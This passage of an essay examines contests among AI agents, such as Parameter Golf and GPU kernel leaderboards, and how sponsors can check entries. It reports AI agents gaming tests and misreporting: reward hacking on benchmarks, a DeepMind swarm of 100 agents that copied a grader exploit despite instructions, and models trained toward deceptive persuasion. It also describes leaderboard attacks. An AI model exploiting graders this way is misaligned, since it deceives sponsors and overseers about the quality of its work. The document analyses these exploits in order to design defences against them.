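They considered three types of problem. Some depend on expertise and effort, with no luck involved. Others depend on the sponsor's taste, as in logo design, and entrants can't know in advance what the sponsor will like. The rest are solved by trial and error, with each entrant testing many candidates and submitting the best. In all three, each entrant does less as the number of entrants grows.

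If the sponsor cares only about the best entry, open entry is always the right choice for problems of taste and for trial and error. For problems of expertise, it is the right choice if skill varies enough compared with how much effort improves a solution. If the sponsor cares only about the average entry, open entry is the wrong choice for all three kinds of problem.

The trial-and-error result depends on the spending formula above. The total number of trials keeps rising with n, so another entrant never hurts, although after the first few it barely helps. Terwiesch and Xu treat four trials by one entrant and six by another as equivalent to ten by a single entrant. This holds only if entrants learn nothing from one trial that helps with the next, but coding agents do learn this way. The agent behind the Washington team's kernels based each edit on its last measurement, so ten steps in a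 row were probably worth more than ten separate first steps.

A later paper in the same journal, *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, corrected a mistake in the part about expertise. More entrants raise the standard the best rival is likely to reach, so a highly skilled entrant may respond by working harder. This makes open entry the right choice more often than earlier papers had concluded. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests and found results that fit the correction. Most people did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

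### Thousands of software contests

Sponsors have often ignored the advice to keep contests small. In 1418, the builders of Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way to build its dome, and they chose Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker they might never have thought to invite. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tell this story in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* before testing when having more entrants helps.

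Their data came from TopCoder, a company that ran regular programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Automated tests scored their programs, and faster work earned more points. TopCoder divided each event into virtual rooms of no more than 20 people, who competed mainly against each other. Some people registered but didn't turn up, so the number of rivals in a room varied largely by chance. This let the researchers compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem while controlling for the contestants' skill ratings. The data covered 9,661 such contests, on 645 problems, from 2001 to 2007.

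The study separated problems that drew on one field, such as simple mathematics, from those that drew on several. The single-field problems could usually be solved by a standard method. One of the harder, multi-field problems was about basketball strategy and combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a program and 47 of those passed the tests. The table shows how many points each additional rival added or subtracted.

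| Problems | Room's average score | Room's top score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.63 | −0.88 |
| One field of knowledge | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Several fields | −2.32 | +2.19 |

The mean of the room averages was about 283 points, so one more rival lowered a room's average by less than 2 percent. The overall effect on the top score was too small to distinguish from zero. Going from 15 to 20 people would lower the top score by about 27 points on a single-field problem and raise it by about 11 on a problem that drew on several fields. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that sponsors should encourage free entry only when nobody knows which approach will work.

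That seems right, but almost every room held 15 to 20 people, so a sponsor can't use the data to decide whether to invite two entrants or five, or to predict what happens between a hundred and a thousand.

It is also unclear how much of the effect would carry over to AI agents. Most of the contests offered no cash, and in those the average score fell by 5.74 points per added rival, at least as much as in the full sample. The contestants were working for rank and reputation, and they could see who their rivals were and who had already submitted. Some of the lost effort may have come from discouragement rather than a calculation about prize money. An owner deciding how much compute to buy for an agent might not be discouraged in the same way, even if they made that calculation.

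### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf had many more entrants, most of whom worked with AI. It ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, according to its official terms (OpenAI, 2026). Entrants had ten minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a small language model on a fixed collection of web text. The model and its training code together could not exceed 16 megabytes.

The organizers measured prediction error in bits per byte, roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower was better. Their starting model scored 1.2244, according to Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*. More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries. OpenAI reran every entry on the record leaderboard and confirmed that each had beaten the previous best when it was submitted.

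Some of the winning entrants carefully tuned existing parts. One early record combined improvements from two or three previous entries and then got a deeper model to work with them. Others stored each of the model's weights in fewer bits, which let them fit a larger model within the size limit. A few made clever use of the evaluation rules, for instance by letting the model learn from text it had already been scored on. Others introduced new designs, including a way to encode capital letters separately from words and a model that ran some of its layers more than once.

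A second track was open to experiments that weren't likely to set records, including models that don't generate text one piece at a time. Half of the entries on its leaderboard beat the starting model, and the best reached 1.12. OpenAI suspects that coding agents helped here in particular, because they let entrants quickly try ideas that might previously have taken too long for a short contest.

The vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI agents. The agents made it easier to set up experiments and understand unfamiliar code, which let more people take part. They also produced many small variations on whichever entry was leading. OpenAI found these variations useful up to a point, because good ideas spread quickly and other people refined them, but they made the important entries harder to pick out.

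Bad ideas spread in the same way. When an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied it and kept developing the invalid approach. The organizers had already had to build their triage bot because there were so many submissions, and entrants made their own tools to help newcomers check whether an entry was valid. One participant and a coding agent published a running bulletin that explained the leading approaches to everyone else.

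The competition produced too many records to look much like a thousand people making independent attempts. If attempts are independent draws from an unchanging distribution of any shape, the nth sets a record with probability 1/n, so 2,000 attempts should produce about eight records. The leaderboard accepted 47. Entrants also ran many private experiments before submitting, so the true number of attempts was higher, but it would take more than a hundred billion billion independent attempts to produce 47 records on average. Scores kept improving because later entrants started from what earlier ones had published.

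### The agent with the most records

An AI agent called Aiden set 7 of the 47 records (about 15 percent), more than any other entrant, while the most successful human set three. *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026) describes Aiden, which Jiang's company, Weco, built to read papers and other people's entries, run its own experiments, and publish those that passed an internal check.

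Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments over 22 days on a single server of H100 chips, which Jiang estimates was at most 4 percent of the contest's visible compute. It submitted only about 25 entries, and 28 percent of them reached the leaderboard. Other entrants also built on its work. At least ten of its entries had ten or more citations each from other entries, while the next contributor had seven entries with at least seven citations each. Jiang doesn't explain how he counted citations.

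Jiang is Weco's chief executive and so has a stake in the result. However, OpenAI reviewed and reproduced the records, and its list of highlights includes an entry from dexhunter, the account that Aiden used. That entry improved on a compression method that another participant had introduced.

Aiden usually worked this way. Jiang traced the ideas behind its records and found that almost all came from published research, other entrants, or related online communities. Some came from people's notes on ideas they had given up on as too hard to implement. A small fraction were original, mostly ways to get around the size limit.

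One record shows how these pieces combined. Aiden took a change to the attention step from a paper about Qwen, a family of Chinese language models. The change lowered the score from 1.0719 to 1.0680 but made the model too large for the rules. Aiden compressed the model to fit, which raised the score to 1.0718 and erased almost all of the gain. Then another entrant published the method for encoding capital letters. Aiden added it, kept experimenting for about five days, and reached 1.0655, roughly 13 percent below the organizers' starting score.

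Agents did less well in some other contests. The AI for Industry Challenge asked teams to make a simulated robot arm plug fibre-optic connectors into ports whose positions changed from trial to trial. In *Post-Qualification Contribution*, one team reports that it worked for six weeks alongside its members' day jobs, relied heavily on coding agents, and missed the top 30. The team found the agents helpful but ran into clear limits.

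### One system with the same compute

If Aiden used at most 4 percent of the visible compute, the whole contest used at least 25 times as much as Aiden did. Aiden's record can't show whether one system would have done as well with all of that compute, because Aiden had access to everyone else's work throughout. A fair test would give a single agent, or a group of agents under one owner, the same total compute and published papers, but none of the other entrants' submissions.

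The closest experiment is in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, where small teams matched much larger groups of agents working separately. It suggests that a contest with secret entries wastes a lot of compute. Parameter Golf avoided some of that waste by making submissions public, but a company could do the same by running all the agents itself and having them share their results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, provides some evidence that such a company could do serious research this way. Their agents outperformed human researchers on an open problem in AI training without a contest.

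A company would find it harder to reproduce the variety of people who entered. The capital-letter method that turned Aiden's failed experiment into a record came from a stranger working on a different part of the problem. A sponsor with plenty of compute and few ideas would therefore gain more from an open competition than a sponsor whose agents already explored widely different approaches.

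## How entrants exploit the scoring rule

On a leaderboard run by GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, the first-placed program recorded a time of 1,203 microseconds for a standard matrix calculation, while the second-placed program took 7,100. The leading entry was invalid because it reused stored results instead of doing the calculation, and it later came off the leaderboard. Twinkle, an AI agent that works for the person whose entry it was, describes the case in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*.

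An entry that exploits the scoring rule can outscore every honest one, because the chip limits how fast a program can run but not how fast it can falsely appear to run. A sponsor who takes the top score will then choose that entry, so a contest selects for exploits as well as for quality.

### One exploit is enough

Suppose each entrant has a probability p of finding and using an exploit that beats all honest work. If the entrants are independent, the chance that at least one of n entrants does so is

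1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 percent, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 percent with one entrant, 63 percent with 100 and 95 percent with 300. The table lists these chances alongside the expected quality of the best honest entry, based on the normal distribution from the last section. The final column assumes that the sponsor checks every entry and catches 90 percent of exploits.

| Entrants | Best honest entry, in standard deviations above average | At least one exploit | At least one uncaught exploit |
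|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 2.88 | 95% | 26% |

Going from 100 to 300 entrants improves the best honest entry by less than 0.4 standard deviations and makes an exploit nearly certain. To bring the risk with 300 entrants back down to 1 percent, the sponsor would have to miss no more than about one exploit in 300.

The calculation assumes that every entrant has the same chance of finding an exploit, that these chances are independent, and that any exploit wins. It also assumes that the scoring rule has a flaw. If there is only an even chance of that, the risk levels off at 50 percent however many agents enter. Independence is also doubtful. A hundred copies of one model that all behaved identically would have the same 1 percent risk as a single copy, but if one cheated, all hundred would. Entrants who can read each other's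 work are not independent either, because an exploit found by one can quickly spread to the others.

### How often agents take a shortcut

AI researchers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking". In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models practical tasks, such as extracting certain records from a long log file, and left shortcuts they could exploit. The models' exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. The highest rate belonged to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but a different final stage of training, had a rate of only 0.6 percent. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also warns evaluators that a model may have had chances to learn such strategies in training.

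Other tests have produced much higher rates. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5 percent. Each data-modelling task in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contained a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but was useless on new data. The paper found reward hacking in 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents.

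*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, argues against pooling such figures into one rate, because the tests differ in what they count and in how much of the scoring an agent can see. A sponsor therefore can't look up the right value of p, but 1 percent looks optimistic for a contest with an easily found flaw.

Telling the agents not to cheat helped only a little. When Prasad's team added a rule against these shortcuts to the instructions, the average cheating rate fell by 6.2 percentage points but stayed above half. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often under the rule. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Ignorance doesn't explain the cheating, since in most of the runs that counted as cheating, six of the seven agents showed in their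 notes that they had recognized the shortcut or doubted their method.

None of these agents had rivals. Rivalry may increase the temptation to exploit the scoring rule, at least for weaker entrants. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which contestants divide their effort between creative work, which the sponsor wants, and routine work, which raises the score without requiring expertise. In the model, competition leads less able contestants to do more routine work than they would alone. The model also predicts that giving more of the prize money to the top finishers increases creative effort.

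Offering a larger first prize could backfire where the checks are weak, because it also rewards a successful exploit. The model does not cover such exploits. The routine work it covers is permitted, such as trying many standard settings. It does predict that sufficiently capable AI would make routine work productive enough to crowd out creative work entirely. The supporting data come from nearly 1,500 programs that people submitted to Kaggle's machine-learning contests before ChatGPT. Stronger contestants did about 50 percent more creative work and about the same amount of routine work, but the data don't show how AI entrants respond to a bigger prize.

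### A flaw spreads through a hundred agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2026) follows one exploit through a group of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their task was to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, the problems ranged from simple ones to unsolved conjectures.

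The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library. The system added every accepted proof to this library. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and said that the organizers would detect it.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let false solutions through, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the remaining 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the exploit spread mostly through the library. Agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, worked out why the grader had accepted them, and copied the method into their own notes.

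Nine of the 100 agents used the exploit without hesitation, and five more refused at first but later used it. Another 24 objected, and the other 62 never noticed it. So 14 of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit used it. The five that changed their minds had seen others cheat without penalty, and some concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff.

One objector audited the library and alerted three other agents. Another confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and filed a bug report. Others went on strike or demanded that the organizers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. But nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a result, remove a false proof from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it.

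These agents had instructions to collaborate, so the case shows how exploits spread but not how rivals behave. It did resemble a contest in that the first accepted solution closed a problem to everyone else. Some agents started cheating because they kept losing to others who submitted fraudulent solutions much faster than honest work allowed. Rivals who kept their entries secret would have had no library to copy from. In Parameter Golf, where entries were public, agents copied and extended invalid ones.

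But secrecy would also make fraud harder to detect, because the agents who uncovered the fraud did so by reading the same library. Paglieri and colleagues recommend keeping communication open and auditable, and adding penalties that increase with repeated offences. They also argue that fixing graders one flaw at a time can't keep up with fast, persistent agents. That may be too pessimistic for a contest with a deadline, since the sponsor can delay the prize until people have examined the winner.

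### Winning over an audience

When people judge the entries, the scoring rule rewards whatever persuades them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the ones the readers preferred. The table below covers a version of the training in which the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

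El and Zou measured success by having each trained model compete against its original version, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement. A separate AI model compared the messages with the source material and flagged harmful ones.

| Task and model | Win rate | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
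| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception is in the table's last row. Most of the increases look larger as relative changes than as absolute ones. For instance, the paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The 14 percent is a rise from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, shown in the first row, while the 6.3 percent comes from the other version of the training.

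The readers were a language model playing different characters. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

How well a jury guards against deception depends largely on whether jurors can check what they read. The simulated readers saw only the competing messages, so a false claim carried no penalty. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case had a silicone body, which the product description never mentioned. A juror with the description could have marked the pitch down. Deep Funding's jurors relied partly on AI-written summaries, so they were less able to check claims. A large contest might also favour deception more strongly than this training did, because its sponsor would keep only the most persuasive of several hundred entries.

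### Agents selected on a hidden grade

Selecting agents by score doesn't always increase cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an AI system rewrite the program that controls a research agent and keep whichever version scored best. The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 32 percent for the last accepted version. The rate was 39 percent for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

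While working on a task, the research agent saw only a public score. It chose one solution to submit, which the system graded on private data. The system kept a rewrite only if its average private grade beat the best so far, so an agent gained nothing by raising its public score through a quirk of the public test. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score, and a sponsor relying on that score might have accepted them.

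The separation was incomplete because the system proposing the rewrites could see the private grades of earlier versions, so it could have fitted its proposals to them. The lower rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks is some evidence against this, since those tasks played no part in the selection.

Srikanth's team measured that rate by comparing a kernel's speed in an isolated test with its speed inside a real training program. A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 percent faster in the test but lost over half of that gain in real use, or crashed. This definition also includes kernels that failed in real use for other reasons, so some of the improvement may reflect better engineering. The count fell from 21 to 12 of 38 cases, along a single line of accepted rewrites.

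Nobody has established what caused the improvement. One rewrite added a standing reminder that the final score would come from private data, though similar reminders did little in Prasad's experiments. Another added a penalty for suspiciously lucky scores, but the penalty never changed which solution the agent picked. The researchers work at Weco, which built Aiden, so they have an interest in the result. Even if the whole improvement is real, an agent that fails this test a third of the time needs close checking.

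### What a sponsor can check

Hidden tests worked well as a safeguard in Prasad's experiments. In the two tasks where agents predicted a number, every run that counted as reward hacking did worse on the hidden data than on the public test, and the typical gap was about 80 times as large as in the other runs. But Prasad's team had planted the shortcuts and knew to leave them out of the hidden data. A sponsor who doesn't know about a flaw may well build it into both tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests to a kernel benchmark, but six hacks were still confirmed after two AI judges audited the code.

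Keeping entrants away from the scoring system also helps. Thaman did this with measures such as removing files that the grader used but the agent didn't need to see. The average exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly 88 percent, and the agents completed just as many tasks. One agent that had copied its answers from such a file solved the same task honestly once the file was gone. These measures take little effort, and a sponsor should probably start with them.

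Rerunning an entry catches false reports and lucky measurements. OpenAI reran all 47 record entries in Parameter Golf, which took about eight hours of training time on its eight-chip server. Rerunning all 2,000 submissions would have taken two weeks. However, an exploit built into an entry will usually work again on the same test. The sponsor learns more by changing the conditions, as Srikanth's team did when it put each kernel into a real training program.

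*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) provides the best evidence from live contests. It describes a system that combines fixed rules written by experts, a check for speeds that the hardware could not physically reach, and an AI judge that looks for new tricks. When the judge flags a new trick with high confidence, the system turns the finding into another fixed rule, which takes little compute to run. In three AMD competitions, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45 percent to 0.37 percent after the organizers introduced the system.

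The fall was measured by comparing earlier and later submissions, so changes in who was entering could explain part of it. The figures also include only detected hacks. Even at 0.37 percent, there were still 152 such submissions, any of which might have taken first place if the organizers had missed it.

Machine-checked proofs offer a stronger guarantee than any set of tests, because a correct proof covers every case. In the DeepMind study, however, the agents exploited the grading program around Lean, and the computer ended up verifying a statement other than the original conjecture. A sponsor can prevent this by checking each proof against its own locked copy of the statement. For software, someone also has to specify exactly what the program should do, and an entrant can exploit a careless specification just as it would a careless test.

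### Penalties, challenges and bounties

The organizers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, tightened enforcement after a series of incidents. One company had hidden encrypted solutions inside its agent, and another had included the test files, which it said was an accident. Under the *Leaderboard integrity update*, an attempt scores zero if the agent exploits a loophole, and a submission is removed if its owner rigged it. An AI judge now reviews every successful attempt, the organizers ask the community to report what it misses, and entrants can challenge a ruling.

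The organizers also promised to publish the judge so that honest entrants could check their work in advance, but dishonest entrants could use it to test exploits before submitting.

A sponsor could also let rivals challenge a winning entry and have a human jury decide. Rivals have the skill and the incentive to inspect the entry, and the jury would only need to study disputed cases. Rivals also have a reason to make false accusations, so a challenger might have to pay a deposit and forfeit it if the jury rejects the claim. Jurors should find it easier to decide whether a program really did its calculation than to compare the worth of two software projects, which Deep Funding's jurors often disagreed about. No one has run a good trial of such a system among AI entrants.

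A bounty pays an entrant for reporting an exploit instead of using it. If the prize is V and the sponsor catches an exploit with probability d, using it is worth (1 − d)V to an entrant who loses nothing when caught. With a $100,000 prize and a 90 percent chance of detection, reporting is the better choice if the bounty exceeds $10,000. If the chance of detection were 50 percent, the bounty would have to exceed $50,000. Sponsors can therefore offer smaller bounties if they detect exploits more reliably, or if entrants caught cheating are banned or lose a deposit.

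Companies already pay for related reports. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for reports of safety problems and possible abuse in its products. The main drawback is having to read false reports, which AI has made very easy to write. *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (Gülen, 2026) describes a 900 percent increase in submissions at Cosmos Labs, a blockchain developer that was receiving 20 to 50 a day.

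Contests make flaws in the scoring rule easier to prove, because whoever reports one can submit a worthless entry that gets a high score. The sponsor can test such entries automatically and ignore reports that come without one. In the DeepMind study, an agent built a working demonstration and reported the flaw without any promise of payment, but there was no person, or program with the power to pause the grading, to receive the report.

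### Tasks that are cheap to check

Checking is easiest when the sponsor needs only the answer itself. If entrants compete to find the shortest delivery route, the sponsor can confirm that the route visits every address and add up the distances. A proof of a fixed mathematical statement is similar. In both cases, the checking program can be short enough for several people to read, and it doesn't matter how the entrant found the answer.

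Kernels and other programs fall between the easiest and hardest entries to score reliably. The sponsor can compare a program's output with a trusted version on new inputs and time it in real use, but no finite set of inputs covers every case, and accurate timing takes care. Forecasts are easy to score and hard to fake if the entrants can't influence the outcome, but the sponsor has to wait for it.

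A flood-defence plan or a company strategy has no comparable test. Its results may take decades to appear, and nobody will see what the rejected plans would have done. Judges have to rely on how convincing the plan looks, and El and Zou's models learned to exploit that kind of judging. For these tasks, a contest can still supply options and criticism, but the sponsor shouldn't assume the highest-scoring entry is the best without investigating it separately.

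## Why the winner's score overstates its quality

Even if nobody cheats and the scoring rule measures the right thing, a contest's winner will usually be worse than its score suggests, because picking the top score favors lucky entries and because entrants repeatedly adjust to the same test.

### Picking the luckiest entry

A test covers a limited sample of cases, so its result includes some error:

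score = true value + error.

Suppose each entrant's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 100 entrants, the winner's expected score is 3.55, but its expected true value is 1.77. A sponsor who could measure true value exactly would expect to get 2.51 from the same entrants, and would need only 16 entrants to expect 1.77.

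Picking the entry with the highest score introduces an upward bias, even though each score is unbiased on its own because good and bad luck are equally likely. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) give the example of three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are farther apart, a pattern that held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007.

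The remedy is to pull each score back towards the average before believing it. If m is the average quality of all entries, then

expected true value = m + w × (score − m),

where w is the variance of true value divided by the sum of the variances of true value and error. In the example both variances are 1, so w is one half and the winner's 3.55 shrinks to 1.77. A sponsor can estimate w by scoring every entry on two separate tests of equal length. The correlation between the two sets of scores is roughly w for a test of that length.

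If every entry takes the same test, shrinking the scores doesn't change who wins, but it can change whether the sponsor adopts the winner. Going by the raw scores, a sponsor whose current program has a true value of 2.5 would replace it with a winner that scored 3.55, and on average the replacement would be worse. Shrinkage can also change the ranking when the sponsor has tested some entries more than others. An entry that scores 3 on the usual test has an expected true value of 1.5. One that scores 2 on a test four times as long has an expected true value of 1.6, because the longer test has a quarter of the error variance, which raises w to 0.8.

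| Entrants | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's true value if the test is four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.90 |

With 100 entrants, making the test four times as long improves the winner's quality almost as much as adding 900 entrants, and it often takes fewer resources.

### Winning margins and noise

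Medical-imaging contests show how large this error can be. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight contests on Kaggle. Each contest had two test sets, and they measured noise by the spread of differences between an entry's two scores. In five contests, the noise was larger than the gap between the winner and an entry at the top-10-percent mark. In a sixth, scores fell between the first test and the second by more than that gap. The winner was clearly better than the 10-percent entry in only two contests.

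The problem also affects published research. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) found that the typical paper on classifying medical images tested its method on 500 images and reported an improvement of about one percentage point. Supporting a claim of such a small improvement would take at least eight times as many images.

A more recent contest had similarly close results. The European Space Agency asked entrants to find hidden triggers in forecasting models and received 1,520 submissions from 217 teams. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the differences among the teams in sixth to twelfth place were not statistically significant. A prize scheme that pays sixth place more than twelfth is therefore partly rewarding luck.

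### Adjusting to the same test

Suppose 2,000 submissions all have a true accuracy of 50 percent, and the sponsor scores them on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The standard deviation of each score is half a percentage point. The best of the 2,000 should score about 51.7 percent, 1.7 points above its true accuracy. With only 100 questions, the best score would be about 17 points too high.

These submissions are made without using earlier scores. An entrant who does use them can inflate the final score much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack in which an entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that scored above 50 percent, and then answers each question by majority vote among them. With 2,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, the vote should score about 60 percent on the test, though it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

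That is a deliberate attack, but an honest entrant does a milder version of it by keeping every change that raises the score. Some of those changes help in general and others help only on this test, and you can't tell which are which from the score alone.

Kaggle addresses this by splitting the test in two. Entrants submit predictions for every item without knowing which items belong to which part. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part. Kaggle uses the other part for a private leaderboard, which it reveals after the deadline and uses to choose the winner. Kaggle also limits how often entrants can submit.

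The answers to the public part can leak completely if it is small. In a lung cancer detection contest, it contained scans from only 198 patients, and the leaderboard showed scores to five digits. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes how one participant used those digits to work out every patient's diagnosis, and how several others copied the method and got perfect public scores. Deep Funding's entrants later got nearly the same result by copying published jury weights.

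A private test stops entrants from tuning their entries to it, but the top private score is still the highest of many noisy results, so it partly reflects luck. In a Kaggle contest on finding blood vessels in kidney scans, which drew 32,391 submissions, the second-placed team scored 0.755 on the private test and 0.04 on the public one. *Vasculature segmentation in 3D hierarchical phase-contrast tomography images of human kidneys* reports that the team rose 1,022 places when the private results came out. Nobody could have tuned an entry to scores they couldn't see, so chance or a difference between the two sets of scans must explain most of the jump. To learn how good the winner is, a sponsor needs a third test that wasn't used to choose it.

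### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt also designed a public leaderboard that resists this kind of adjustment. The organizer first picks a step size, say one percentage point, and then measures each new entry's error rate on the test. If that rate is lower than the best rate displayed so far by more than one step, the leaderboard displays it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old number.

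For example, a first entry with an error rate of 30.2 percent is shown as 30. A second has a rate of 29.4 percent, but its owner sees 30 again because the improvement is less than a full point. A third has a rate of 28.7 percent and is shown as 29. The second entry's owner never learns that the change helped slightly on this test, and so can't collect hundreds of such gains.

The mathematical guarantee holds whatever strategy the entrant uses. After k submissions on a test of n items, the displayed rate will very probably be within a constant multiple of

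(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true error rate of the best entry so far. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can create an error that grows with √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies that error by ten. With 10,000 test items, it raises the Ladder's bound by only about 10 percent.

The proof counts the possible entries. An error rate can't fall below zero, so with a one-point step the displayed rate can improve only about 100 times. This limits how many different sequences of replies an entrant could see, and therefore how many entries those replies could lead to. The organizer can treat all these possible entries as if they had been written down before the contest, so ordinary statistics limit how inaccurate the test can be for any of them.

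The bound is very loose. With 2,000 submissions and 10,000 items, even the best choice of step guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 17 points of the true score, at 95 percent confidence. Blum and Hardt's experiments were more encouraging. They used a version that sets its own step by requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the two entries. Under their voting attack, this version kept the bias small while the ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

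A leaderboard that compares each entry with its own team's best score is vulnerable to one person opening many accounts and combining what each one learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An owner of AI agents could run a thousand of them under different names, so the sponsor would need either a thousand times as much test data or a way to check who owns each entrant. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each entry with the scores at every rank on the board instead, which does not rely on accounts.

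### Why human contests held up

Most popular contests showed little of the overfitting that the theory suggests they should have. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions and the largest with more than 35,000. Public and private scores rose together, and even among the best submissions the gap was typically less than one percentage point. If entrants had fitted their work to the public test, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stood still.

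Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy. Five had noticeably larger gaps between public and private scores, but each had an obvious problem, such as a test with only 90 or 100 items, or public and private parts that came from different sources. They recommend at least 10,000 test items and doubt that limiting submissions does much good.

This is compatible with the medical-imaging results. A one-point gap matters little to someone checking whether a method is about 90 percent accurate, but it can easily exceed the winner's lead. The medical contests also tended to have small test sets, because patients' scans are hard to collect and share.

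More recent contests with small tests have had larger gaps. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a contest among AI agent designs in which the top public score for planning was 72.73 percent. One entry with that score lost 9 points on hidden scenarios, and two other high-scoring designs lost 18 and 26. Eight successes in eleven attempts would give a score of 72.73 percent, so a single scenario may have been worth 9 points. One design with a fallback plan would have overtaken several entries that had scored 18 points higher in public.

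The organizers of a 2025 contest on understanding films built their private test from films released while the contest was running, so no entrant could have trained on them in advance. The team that led the public leaderboard finished outside the top three, according to *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026).

### Choosing the best of 27 private tries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The optimizer's curse applies here too, but the entrant chooses the winning version and the public never sees the rejected scores.

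To measure the effect, the researchers, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points on each side, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. An owner who could keep the better score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

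Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much a company gains from 27 tries. Singh and colleagues' simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. Arena replied that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. If the margins in Cohere's test are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on that many votes.

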